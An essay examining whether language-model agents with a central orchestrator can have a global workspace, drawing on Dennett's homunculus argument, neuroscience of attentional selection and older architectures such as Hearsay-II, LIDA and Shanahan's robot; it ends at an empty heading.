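Positing a homunculus, a little person inside the head who looks at pictures sent by the eyes, doesn't explain vision, because we would then need to explain how the little person sees. Adding a second, smaller person would only postpone the problem. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this regress to argue that the brain could contain no inner observer. *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) makes a related criticism of the Cartesian theatre.

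Against an orchestrator, the argument would be:

1. Workspace theory is meant to explain how a system made of limited parts brings the relevant information to bear on a problem.
2. A selector that understands every candidate and judges its relevance already has most of that ability.
3. An explanation that relies on such a selector assumes most of what it was meant to explain.
4. So such a selector has no place in the theory.

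In his own version, Dennett contrasts the brain with oligarchies in which people can gain influence only if the King knows them, because the King hands out all power. He argues that the brain has no King. Contents gain influence by competing with one another, and the most influential one dominates until another displaces it. An account of attention therefore has to work "without presupposing a single attention-giving source". Dennett also attributes the benefits of consciousness to the specialists' access to one another, not their access to a higher executive. An agent whose tools report only to the orchestrator looks much like one of these oligarchies.

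But Dennett considers homunculi harmless if they are "more stupid and ignorant than the intelligent agent they compose". We can then explain each one as a group of simpler ones, and continue until the parts are so simple that machines could replace them. He even allows the brain an executive, which he describes as a coalition that controls later competitions for a while, but he requires a finished theory to break this executive down into unconscious parts that work without supervision.

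Baars gives the same reply, saying of his theory that ["you don't have a little self sitting in the theatre"]. Yet Baars (2004), in *The evidence is overwhelming for an observing self in the brain*, argues that the brain does contain an observing self. The two claims are compatible because the self he accepts is a set of executive systems, connected to goals, that take in conscious information and use it to make decisions, rather than a spectator for whom the brain puts on the whole show.

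One of Baars's examples comes from research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. A language system in the left half can observe what appears on the right side of the visual field, interpret it and control the right hand. He cites Dennett's view that such a self raises no philosophical problem if it breaks down into subsystems that are not themselves homunculi.

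The reply is less clearly helpful when the selector is the most capable part of the system. Dennett's phrase requires the part to be both less intelligent and less well informed than the whole. A typical orchestrator is less well informed than the whole agent, because it does not know what is in an unopened file or what a test will show. But it is not much less intelligent. The agent could still reason about code fairly well without the test runner and the file reader, whereas it could not reason at all without the model. Saying that the agent picks out what matters because its orchestrator does therefore explains very little.

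This is a problem for an explanation, but it does not stop anyone from building such an agent. A regress arises only if the analysis never reaches simple parts. The analysis of a language model does reach them, because the model is a program that performs arithmetic, which is where Dennett wanted the series of homunculi to end. How the arithmetic amounts to good selection remains unexplained, and the explanation has to come from inside the model, where some researchers think the workspace is. A designer can use a very capable selector without contradiction, but should not credit the surrounding architecture with the selector's judgement.

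How much the selector has to understand also matters. A rule that compares four numbers requires no understanding of the candidates, so it easily passes Dennett's test. A small model that only rates urgency would probably pass too, if the specialists did the difficult work. The homunculus objection is most serious when one powerful model reads and judges every proposal. The objection about missing candidates does not apply to such a model, because it has plenty to choose from.

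### Replacing one feature at a time

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test which features a theory of consciousness needs by imagining a conscious system, changing one feature and asking whether the system would still be conscious. For instance, they add a specialist that can send information to the workspace but receives nothing back. They find it implausible that adding it would make the system unconscious, and conclude that a broadcast need not reach every specialist.

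People may have different intuitions about consciousness in such cases. Intuition matters less for the narrower question of whether the specialists' contents still compete to enter the workspace after each change, because the design mostly settles the answer.

Start with four specialists that work continuously and whose contents inhibit one another. A simple mathematical model of this is

d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *x<sub>i</sub>* (*s<sub>i</sub>* − Σ<sub>j</sub> *x<sub>j</sub>*)

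Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of content *i*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its strength, a positive number that includes any support from other specialists. The sum runs over all four contents, so activity in any of them slows the growth of all of them. The ratio *x<sub>i</sub>*/*x<sub>j</sub>* is therefore proportional to exp((*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)*t*). If every content starts with some activity and one is stronger than the rest, that one eventually takes over and activity in the others falls toward zero. This takes longer when the strongest content is only slightly stronger than the next.

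**A central comparator.** Mutual inhibition could be replaced by a component that measures the four strengths and admits the strongest content. In this model, the comparator always picks the same winner as mutual inhibition, but it doesn't take longer when the contest is close. If contents inhibited their rivals more than themselves, an established winner could also keep out a slightly stronger newcomer. A plain comparator would not allow this, though a designer could reproduce the effect by giving the current winner a bonus. The contents still compete, because they exist before the comparison, their strength determines the result, and three of the four lose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this step, since they do not require ignition.

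**A language model that reads every proposal.** The next case replaces the comparator with a language model. Strength no longer settles the result, because the model may or may not take it into account. The proposals can still compete, just as essays compete for a prize even though they have no effect on one another and the judges may choose badly. But the proposals must be able to affect the decision. If the model would have picked the test runner whatever the others had offered, the competition was only nominal. The homunculus objection becomes serious at this step, but it concerns how much the arrangement explains, and the contents can still compete.

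**A language model that calls specialists on demand.** Competition is lost at this step because the specialists no longer produce contents for the model to compare. The model's intelligence and central position cannot be the cause, since both were already present in the previous step.

A different combination of these features supports this diagnosis. Suppose specialists can inhibit one another and there is no central selector, but an outside timetable runs them one at a time, with each finishing and clearing its result before the next begins. The current specialist then has no rival to inhibit, and whatever it produces enters the workspace. So a system can have competition with a central selector, or lack competition without one.

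Calling tools on demand may also remove more than the competition between them. An agent that calls its tools one at a time still has the tools, but they no longer work in parallel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not think their method can remove the more basic parts of global workspace theory. If they imagine a conscious system without its parallel specialists, they have no strong intuition that it would still be conscious.

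Tait and colleagues suggest looking for the difference in a real system by interfering with its selector. In a genuine workspace, they would expect the specialists to keep producing candidates much as before, while the system became indecisive, switched back and forth or broadcast incoherent contents. Without its comparator, the system above would still have four contents but no way to choose between them. If we disabled an orchestrator that calls specialists on demand, no new candidates would appear.

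In an intermediate design, the specialists run all the time and leave reports in a folder, but the orchestrator opens only the reports it chooses. The reports are candidates for selection, but a report's contents can't affect whether the orchestrator opens it. For the reports to compete, the orchestrator needs some information about each one before it chooses. Even an urgency score on the outside of each report would allow a serious finding to displace a trivial one.

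### A worked example

The following case is constructed, and its numbers do not come from any real agent. A coding agent is repairing failing tests. Its workspace has one slot, and four specialists have each produced a candidate. One of the candidates is an alarm from a log monitor, which nobody requested, about a fault in the disk. Each candidate has a strength and a relevance to the current goal, both between 0 and 1. The selector combines them using a weight *w*:

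score = *w* × strength + (1 − *w*) × relevance

| Candidate | Strength | Relevance | Score with equal weights (*w* = 0.5) | Score with more weight on strength (*w* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.75** | 0.69 |
| Code search | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Memory | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Disk-fault alarm | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.575 | **0.725** |

With equal weights, the test runner beats the alarm 0.75 to 0.575. When strength has a weight *w* of 0.7, the alarm wins 0.725 to 0.69. They tie at 0.7 when *w* = 2/3. The weight determines how easily a strong but seemingly irrelevant signal can interrupt the agent, and workspace theory does not specify what it should be.

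With equal weights, the alarm would lose even at the maximum strength of 1, since its score would rise only to 0.6. Competition still has an advantage over calling on demand, because the alarm is shut out only while something else scores higher. If the tests then pass and the code search has nothing more to report, the only remaining rival is memory, with 0.45, and the alarm gets in with its original score of 0.575.

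Now suppose that the agent calls specialists on demand, and the orchestrator does not call the log monitor. There is then no alarm to score, so changing its strength or weight would make no difference, and it could not get in even during a quiet period. The orchestrator might still discover the fault indirectly, for example if the fault caused a test to fail with a disk error and the orchestrator investigated.

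One simple remedy is for the program to run the monitor every ten turns and show any alarm to the orchestrator, so that a fault would go unattended for at most ten turns. This works because the orchestrator no longer decides whether to run the monitor. Another is to add a second slot reserved for the strongest candidate, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reserve places for the most salient perceptions. The alarm would then get in whatever the weight, and the test runner would keep the other slot.

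In practice, there are good reasons to use a language model to choose among the four candidates. It can reassess the scores. A relevance of 0.2 may be far too low for the alarm, because there is little point in repairing code on a disk that may lose the changes. With equal weights, the alarm would win if its relevance were above 0.55. The model might also infer that the disk fault is causing the test failures, which a formula that scores each candidate separately cannot do.

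The drawback is that the model's choice is less predictable. A fixed rule with *w* = 0.7 admits this alarm every time, but a model might exclude it because the user asked only about tests. It might also choose differently when the candidates appear in another order. Running the model many times while varying only the alarm's severity would show whether strength still affects the choice.

The limit of one slot is also harder to enforce, because the model has to read all four candidates to choose between them. If the same model then repairs the code with all four still in its context, the losing candidates may influence its work almost as much as the winner does. Some influence is acceptable, since Dennett notes that the losers of competitions in the brain can leave traceable effects, but Tait and colleagues rule out influence comparable to the winner's. The model could also fit two candidates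 into the slot by writing one sentence that mentions both the test failures and the disk fault. To make the limit effective, the designer could have a separate model choose one candidate without rewriting it, and pass only that candidate to the rest of the agent.

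## Brain experiments on how contents are selected

Global workspace theory was developed to explain the brain, and neuroscientists have spent decades studying how the brain selects contents. Their experiments can show how the brain does this, but not that every workspace must do it the same way. The experiments are still relevant to orchestrators, because if the brain turned out to have a central selector, it would be hard to argue that having one disqualifies an agent from having a global workspace. Designers may also want to know how the brain selects contents if it has no central selector.

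### Competition in the visual cortex

A neuron in the visual system responds only to things in one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. In the first visual area of the cortex, receptive fields near the centre of gaze are about 0.2 degrees across. In the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects, they can be about 25 degrees across, so one field often contains several objects. The more objects it contains, the less information the neuron's firing carries about any one of them.

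Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, propose that objects compete for visual neurons. Some objects have an advantage because they are bright, new or unlike their surroundings, and others because they match what the animal is looking for. On this view, known as biased competition, attention is "an emergent property" of many such contests, and no separate mechanism has to direct it.

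In 1985, Moran and Desimone recorded from neurons in monkeys that were judging a target at one location and ignoring a distractor at another. When both objects lay inside a neuron's receptive field, the neuron responded mainly to the target, as if the field had shrunk around it. When one of them lay outside the field, attention did not change the neuron's response. Later studies found that attention can affect the response to a single object, but usually less than when two objects share the field.

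In 1993 Chelazzi and colleagues recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys while two pictures competed for selection. The monkeys saw a picture to remember and then, after a delay, two pictures together, and had to look at the one that matched. At first, neurons responded to the picture they preferred, whether or not it was the target, so both pictures were represented before either was selected. Within 200 milliseconds, the neurons that preferred the wrong picture had become less active, about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved.

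Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone, in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, measured how far attention tips the balance. They recorded 158 neurons in three monkeys while showing two coloured bars, a "reference" and a "probe", separately and together. A neuron's response to the pair was roughly a weighted average of its responses to each bar alone:

*R*<sub>pair</sub> = *w* × *R*<sub>probe</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *R*<sub>reference</sub>

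In visual area V4, attending to the probe raised its weight *w* from 0.49 to 0.83, and attending to the reference lowered it from 0.60 to 0.21. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for the probe alone and 5 times for the reference alone. With these weights, attending to the probe would raise its response to the pair from about 12 to about 17, and attending to the reference would lower it from 14 to about 8. The weights come from the neurons that attention affected significantly. In neighbouring area V2, the shift was about a quarter smaller when Reynolds and colleagues also included the neurons without a significant effect.

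So the loser keeps about a fifth of the influence, and the result looks more like a softmax blend than a complete win. But the apparent blend may come from averaging. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* reports evidence that a neuron can switch between responding to one object and to another, which would look like a blend when averaged.

These contests take place in the visual cortex, before anything reaches a workspace. They show how a candidate becomes strong, which may be most of selection, but they do not show it entering the workspace.

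### Where the bias comes from

Competition can be local and still be biased by a central source. In the monkey experiments, something had to carry the instruction about what to look for. V4 neurons fire faster when the monkey is attending to a place in their receptive field, even before anything appears there. Neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex also stay active while a monkey keeps a location in mind. Desimone and Duncan conclude that the bias probably comes from the circuits for working memory, perhaps especially in the prefrontal cortex. This fits the theory's claim that the current contents of the workspace influence what enters next.

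Evidence from brain damage gives little support to the idea of a single control site. People with damage on one side of the brain often neglect the opposite side of space, and may shave only half of their face or copy only half of a drawing. Desimone and Duncan list reports of neglect after damage to the parietal cortex, the frontal cortex, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the midbrain, among other places. Neglect tends to get worse when something on the unaffected side competes for attention.

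Monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex on one side tended to look toward that side when objects appeared on both. Damaging the parietal cortex on the other side corrected the bias. This makes sense if the two sides compete and the first injury had given one of them an advantage. It would be very odd if the first injury had destroyed part of a single controller, since destroying more of it should have made things worse.

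### Binocular rivalry and the attentional blink

When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, and so on, rather than a steady mixture, even though neither picture changes. This is called binocular rivalry. Raising the contrast of one picture makes people see it for more of the time. Trying to keep seeing one picture can also make it last longer each time it appears, but does not stop the alternation. The strength of the picture and the person's goals therefore both affect which picture is seen, but neither fully controls it.

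In the 1990s, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to report which of two competing pictures they saw while the researchers recorded from their neurons. In the earliest visual areas, only about one neuron in five changed its firing along with the report. In the inferior temporal cortex, about nine in ten did. The suppressed picture thus enters the visual system but loses the competition at some later stage. In most models, perception alternates between the pictures because two groups of neurons inhibit each other. The winning group suppresses its rival until the winner fatigues, and the rival then takes over.

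Frontal regions are active when the perceived picture switches, which might mean that they cause the switch. But when Frässle and colleagues (2014) inferred what people saw from their pupils and reflexive eye movements, without asking them to report it, most of the frontal activity disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) could still tell what monkeys were seeing by recording from their prefrontal neurons, even though the monkeys made no report. The prefrontal cortex may well receive the winning content, then, but this doesn't show that it selects that content.

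In the attentional blink, the competing items arrive one after the other. An experimenter flashes about ten items a second at the same spot and asks people to report two of them. People often miss the second target if it comes between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first. Luck, Vogel and Shapiro (1996) found that a brain wave sensitive to whether a word fits its context was just as strong for missed words as for reported ones, which shows that the brain still registers a missed word's meaning. The missed word had become a fairly well-processed candidate for the workspace, but it arrived while the first target was occupying the system.

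Workspace theorists treat the attentional blink as evidence for ignition. Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene (2005) compared the brain's electrical responses when people saw the second target, a word, and when they missed it. The responses were the same until about 270 milliseconds, and several later waves of activity followed only the words that people saw. In an earlier experiment, Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate the visibility of such words on a continuous scale, and most ratings fell near one end or the other.

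Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2011) found more gradual ratings when they changed the experimental conditions, so the all-or-none pattern may depend partly on the task. Pitts and colleagues (2014) found that one of the main late waves did not appear when people saw a shape that was irrelevant to their task, so that wave may reflect what people do with a content after it has entered the workspace. The attentional blink is still good evidence that one content can shut out another that the brain has already processed, but it is weaker evidence about what happens in the brain when a content enters the workspace.

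### Hearing one's own name

In these experiments, people were mostly looking for the contents that won the competition. The clearest case of a content winning when people weren't looking for it comes from hearing. In 1959 Neville Moray had people repeat aloud a message played to one ear while a different message played to the other. They remembered almost nothing of the ignored message, but about a third of them noticed their own name in it.

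Later experiments have confirmed the effect, at varying rates. In a 1990s repetition, about a third of participants again noticed their name, and in a more recent preregistered replication 29% did. In *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, 42 of 81 participants (52%) noticed their name, and drinking alcohol made no detectable difference. Only four of the 81 noticed a second name that the experimenters had inserted for comparison, so the effect does not extend to names in general.

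In the preregistered replication, people who noticed their name also made more mistakes in repeating the other message at around that time. The name may have displaced the message, as a workspace with limited capacity would require. But their attention could also have already drifted to the ear they were supposed to ignore, so some of the effect may come from lapses of top-down attention.

Research on working memory is consistent with this. Two studies found that people with low working-memory capacity were more likely to notice their names, perhaps because they are worse at blocking distractions. The alcohol study found no such difference, but it split its participants at the median, which is less sensitive than comparing the highest and lowest quarters. If the difference is real, openness to interruption comes partly from weak control of attention. The weight on strength in the earlier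 disk-fault alarm example involves the same trade-off between openness to interruption and resistance to distraction.

The usual rate also means that about two thirds of people miss their own name. Unrequested content can therefore enter the brain's workspace, but not reliably, so the brain is a poor model for an alarm that must get in every time.

### A supervisor that biases the contest

In the best-known psychological model of central control, the controller has a modest role. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in a 1986 paper, started from the fact that people do many things without deliberate attention. They supposed that each routine action, such as pouring tea or changing gear, has a schema, a learned program that controls it. Sights, sounds and other schemas activate many schemas at once. Schemas that need the same resource, such as the same hand, inhibit one another, and a schema runs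 when its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this process contention scheduling.

A second system, the supervisory attentional system, deals with situations that routine cannot handle, including planning, danger, unfamiliar tasks and strong habits that a person needs to resist. It influences selection indirectly, by activating some schemas and inhibiting others, and contention scheduling then selects the winner as usual.

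In an example with invented numbers, a driver sets out for a shop on a Saturday along the road that leads to work. At the junction, the schema for turning toward work has an activation of 0.7 and the schema for turning toward the shop has 0.5. If the supervisory system adds 0.3 to the shop schema, that schema wins by 0.8 to 0.7. If a conversation distracts the driver and the extra activation lapses, the driver makes the familiar mistake of turning toward work.

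According to the model, a person whose supervisory system is damaged will still act, but habit and surroundings will determine how. The person will be unable to stop following a schema when it is strong, and will be easily distracted when no schema is. Patients with frontal lobe damage show both problems. Brenda Milner (1963) had patients sort cards by a rule that changed without warning, and many with frontal damage kept using the old rule even when told they were wrong. In 1983 François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects he put in front of them. Given a jug of water and a glass, they would pour themselves a drink without being asked.

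Lhermitte's patients may have used the objects because they thought he wanted them to. Shallice and colleagues (1989) addressed this possibility by studying a patient who picked up and used nearby objects while he was supposed to be doing other tasks, which is hard to explain as an attempt to comply. Still, frontal injuries are often large and affect more than one function, and behaviour this dramatic is rare. The evidence supports a division between routine selection and its supervision better than it supports any detailed account of how the supervision works.

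When this supervisor fails, the contest continues and the patient picks up the jug, but if an orchestrator that calls tools on demand fails, the tools do nothing. A closer equivalent in software would be a model that adjusts the scores of candidates that specialists are already producing and leaves a fixed rule to pick the winner. Norman and Shallice's model mostly concerns actions, so applying it to the contents of a workspace is an extrapolation.

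### The basal ganglia as a central switch

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex, are the strongest candidate for a central selector in the brain. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argue in *The basal ganglia* that these structures evolved to settle conflicts between systems that need the same limited resource. For instance, an animal cannot eat and flee at the same time because both require its legs and mouth.

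Part of their argument is that a central switch reduces wiring when there are many competitors. If each of *n* competitors inhibits every other one directly, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a central switch, each competitor needs only one connection to the switch and one back, or 2*n* in total.

| Competitors | Connections with mutual inhibition | Connections with a central switch | Extra connections for one more competitor |
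|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 against 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 against 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 against 2 |

The two designs need the same number of connections when there are three competitors, and the switch needs fewer when there are more than three. Redgrave and colleagues add that the switch and the systems it serves can each evolve without disturbing the other.

In their model, systems throughout the brain that can command an action have direct connections to the motor system. By default, the output of the basal ganglia blocks these connections. Each command system also sends the basal ganglia a signal of its urgency, or salience. The basal ganglia lift the block for the most salient command and keep or strengthen it for the rest.

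Such a switch needs only the salience of each command, not its content, as long as salience is measured on a common scale so that hunger can be compared with fear. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons might carry a command's content while the overall intensity carries its salience. They also suggest that the comparison relies on mutual inhibition inside the basal ganglia, where the connections are short. On this account, selection is central because all commands pass through one place, where they compete.

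When a drug silences the output of the basal ganglia to part of the midbrain, a rat seems unable to resist turning toward anything that touches its whiskers, and biting it if it can. The rat still coordinates its head and mouth well, so the drug seems to remove a block on these movements without impairing them. Parkinson's disease may involve the opposite fault, in which the brain has trouble lifting the block.

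It is less certain that the basal ganglia select thoughts as well as actions. Redgrave and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and deny that the basal ganglia "have a monopoly on selection". *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes an influential model that goes further. In it, loops between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia act as a gate that opens to let new information into working memory and closes to protect what is already there. If that model were right, the brain would have something close to a central selector for a workspace.

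Recent tests have not found the model's proposed gate in the basal ganglia. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* used a powerful scanner to look for activity in the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, when the gate should have been opening. It found no increase there, and the activity was mostly in frontal and parietal regions. The task may not have captured the gate exactly as the model describes, so the result counts against the model without refuting it. *Conscious perception and the modulatory role of dopamine* tested a drug that stimulates one type of dopamine receptor, since dopamine helps regulate the basal ganglia. The drug had no effect on the attentional blink or on the perception of briefly shown and masked images. This is weak evidence against a gate, because a gate could depend on other receptors.

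The wiring argument also applies to software. A tool added to an orchestrator has to be connected to only one component, whereas if the tools all inhibited one another, it would have to be connected to every other tool. This is a good reason to have a hub. But on this account, the basal ganglia constantly receive salience signals from all the competitors, which makes them more like the central comparator described earlier than like an orchestrator that calls tools on demand.

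### The Cogitate test of the neuronal workspace

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration, published a test of the neuronal version of workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

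In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They measured brain activity with functional MRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors in 102, and with electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw. It also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, since both events change what is in the workspace.

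The results only moderately supported the first prediction. A computer using signals from prefrontal electrodes could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, it was right more than 95% of the time. It could not tell from the prefrontal signals which way a face was pointing or which particular face or object was shown, although people could see these things clearly.

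The second prediction did worse. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end. A looser analysis found one electrode with both bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear.

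*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of the result, reports that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. The review argues that insensitive methods cannot explain the missing bursts, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other regions responded clearly when pictures disappeared.

A defender could argue that a picture's disappearance may never have gained access to the workspace because nobody had any reason to notice it. Since the prefrontal cortex responded to the appearance of pictures that were equally irrelevant to the task, the defender would also have to argue that appearances attract attention more strongly than disappearances. That is plausible, since Desimone and Duncan describe a bias toward objects that appear suddenly, but it would need its own test. Ferrante and colleagues mention another option, which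 is to keep the workspace but give up the claim about its location. That would be easier for Baars, who gives the workspace no fixed location, than for Dehaene, whose version relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex.

The experiment is less informative about selection than about what happens afterwards, because people saw one picture at a time, in the centre of the screen, with nothing competing against it. The results cast doubt on whether the prefrontal cortex receives all conscious content and whether the workspace updates through ignition, but they don't show how one content is selected when several compete. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many individual neurons.

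## Earlier computer models and how each picks a winner

Researchers have to infer from brain experiments how one content beats another, but they write the rule into a computer model themselves, so we can see exactly how much of the selecting a single component does. They have been building such models since the 1970s. Some are workspaces in Baars's sense and others are precursors. Their selection methods range from a single scheduler that decides what runs next to a tournament with no central controller.

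### Hearsay-II and its scheduler

The blackboard that inspired Baars came from a line of speech programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay-II, which reached its final form in 1976, understood spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, call its specialists knowledge sources. The knowledge sources communicated only through the blackboard. Each had a condition, which specified the kind of change on the blackboard it responded to, and an action, which posted or altered a hypothesis. A hypothesis was a guess about part of the sentence, with a credibility rating.

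One cycle ran roughly like this:

1. A knowledge source changed the blackboard, for instance by posting a phrase.
2. A monitoring program noticed the change and put on a waiting list every knowledge source that had registered an interest in changes of that kind.
3. The scheduler gave each item on the list a priority.
4. The scheduler ran the item with the highest priority, which often changed the blackboard again.

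Erman and colleagues trace how the program processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" An early knowledge source posted 90 guesses at single words, four of them correct. Another combined guesses into four promising fragments: "are" at the start of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). Each fragment triggered a knowledge source that predicted which words could come just before or after it. The scheduler ran this prediction for the first three. "Eight" produced nothing useful, but the two correct fragments, "are" and "and Feldman", produced such good results that the scheduler never ran the prediction for "Shaw and Marvin".

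A specialist had offered to make that prediction, and its offer lost to higher-ranked offers on the list. The uncalled security scanner never gets to compete. But the offer was for work whose result did not yet exist. The scheduler judged each offer by the hypotheses that had triggered it and by a rough description of the changes it was likely to make, which is much like judging a report by its urgency score without reading it.

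Hayes-Roth and Lesser (1976), in *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System*, set out five principles for the priorities:

- **Competition:** run the best of several alternatives first, and hold back work that an existing result has made unnecessary.
- **Validity:** prefer work on credible data.
- **Significance:** prefer work that could bring the system closer to a complete sentence.
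- **Efficiency:** prefer knowledge sources that are reliable and cheap.
- **Goal satisfaction:** prefer work that would meet a current goal.

The validity principle acts as bottom-up attention and the goal principle as top-down attention. The knowledge sources themselves post the goals on the blackboard. For example, a goal might be to get more word guesses in the middle of the sentence. This would raise the priority of any knowledge source that could supply them, without naming one. Voluntary attention works in much the same way in Baars's account.

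To apply the competition principle, the scheduler needs a view of the whole sentence. For each moment *t* in the recording, Hayes-Roth and Lesser define

*S*(*t*) = the largest *V*(*h*) among hypotheses *h* that cover *t*

where *V* is higher for hypotheses that are more credible, cover more of the sentence and are closer to a full interpretation. If *S* is already high for some stretch, an offer to produce a weaker guess about the same stretch drops down the list. A component that only compared two offers with each other could not work this out.

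The scheduling made a large difference. On one set of test sentences, Erman and colleagues report a 29% error rate with priorities and 48% when the system ran everything eligible in each round. The version with priorities also took less than half the processing time. But the gain depended on good ratings. For single words, the correct guess ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 wrong ones. Letting these ratings steer the early stages made the results worse, so Erman and colleagues ran those stages in a fixed order and started selecting only once there were sequences of words to rate.

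The scheduler is an orchestrator in the sense that it alone decides which specialist runs next. But it contains no list of what each specialist is for, and it can choose only among specialists that have already put themselves forward. Hayes-Roth and Lesser considered and rejected a central module with built-in rules for calling each specialist. Such a module would need changing whenever someone added or removed a specialist, and nobody could write down in advance the right sequence of calls for every situation.

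HWIM, a rival speech system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, used an approach that Hearsay-II's designers had rejected. After a first pass over the sound, its control module called the grammar and dictionary specialists directly. Because the control module had information about how its specialists behaved, one of its strategies could guarantee that the first complete sentence it found was the best it would find. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee, so it had to estimate when to stop.

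Hearsay-II was also less accurate than a third system, HARPY, which compiled nearly all its knowledge into one large network and had no separate specialists for grammar or vocabulary when it ran. On the same task, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences and Hearsay-II 9%, and HARPY used about a third as much computing. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to HARPY's more thorough debugging, and expected HARPY to struggle with knowledge that did not fit its network. The argument for a blackboard was that new specialists are easy to add, which may be why developers have recently returned to it with language models as the specialists.

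I would call Hearsay-II an ancestor of the workspace rather than an example of one.

 

Its store was not small, since all 90 word guesses could stay on the blackboard together. What was scarce was processing time.

Barbara Hayes-Roth's 1985 blackboard architecture moved part of the scheduler's job onto a blackboard too. Some specialists work on the problem and others work on control, and both kinds wait on the same list. A control specialist might post a decision to concentrate on the end of the sentence for now. The scheduler then favours work that fits this decision until another one replaces it. The scheduler can stay simple because many specialists decide what matters, and anyone can inspect their decisions. This partly meets Dennett's demand that a theory break its executive down into simpler parts.

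### LIDA and learning from the broadcast

Stan Franklin and his colleagues, including Baars, built LIDA as a working version of global workspace theory. In each cycle, perception and memory assemble a picture of the current situation in a preliminary store. Small programs called attention codelets then search this picture, each for a particular kind of content, and form coalitions around what they find. The coalition with the highest activation wins, and the workspace broadcasts its content to the rest of the system, which uses it to choose an action.

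In the coding agent, one codelet might look for anything related to failing tests and another for anything related to security. The second would pick up the exposed password even while the agent was busy with the tests. Selection therefore has two steps. Many specialized codelets put candidates forward, and then a simple comparison of activation picks the winner, so no component has to interpret all the candidates.

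The broadcast also drives learning. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) say its outcomes reinforce both later actions and later admission to the workspace. If broadcasting the password proved useful, similar content would have a better chance of admission next time. Hearsay-II had no such learning, and its developers set important scheduling parameters by hand after watching practice runs. Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with recent language agents and list the combination of limited competition, broadcast and learned admission among the features the recent agents still lack.

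### Shanahan's robot and imagined outcomes

In LIDA, a candidate's strength depends on what the system has already perceived and learned. In the model from Shanahan (2006), *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, strength also depends on imagined consequences. That model's controller, a network of almost 40,000 artificial neurons, drove a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot stood among three coloured cylinders and could see only the one in front of it.

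This controller runs two competitions. In the first, three motor areas can each propose an action, and a component modelled on the basal ganglia selects the most salient one. The component blocks even the selected action until that action's salience passes a threshold. In the second, the workspace broadcasts an image to several association areas, which respond with images of what the robot would see if it acted. These images compete to enter the workspace next, and the same component helps select among them, so that the robot imagines the result of the action it is considering.

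Shanahan reports one episode step by step:

| Cycle | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | A green cylinder comes into view. One motor area recommends turning right and another turning left. Turning right is more salient, but the block holds. |
| 7–8 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder. The association areas produce a red cylinder, expected after a right turn, and a blue one, expected after a left turn. The red one enters the workspace. |
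| 11–13 | Training has marked red as bad, so the salience of turning right falls and turning left takes the lead. |
| 14–16 | The controller reloads the green cylinder and broadcasts it again. |
| 20–23 | The blue cylinder enters the workspace. Training has marked blue as good, so the salience of turning left rises past the threshold and the robot turns left. |

The initially strongest action loses because the robot has predicted its outcome. The selector is still a single comparator that measures salience without processing content. The areas that predict outcomes and the component that marks them as good or bad provide the judgement. An agent built this way could handle the earlier disk-fault alarm by imagining the loss of its repaired code, which would raise the alarm's score before the comparison.

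The demonstration is small, and Shanahan set up the robot's associations with a training script. The competition is also incomplete, because only imagined images have to compete for entry to the workspace. A new sight overwrites whatever is there, which comes close to the "last write wins" rule that Tait and colleagues don't count as selection.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

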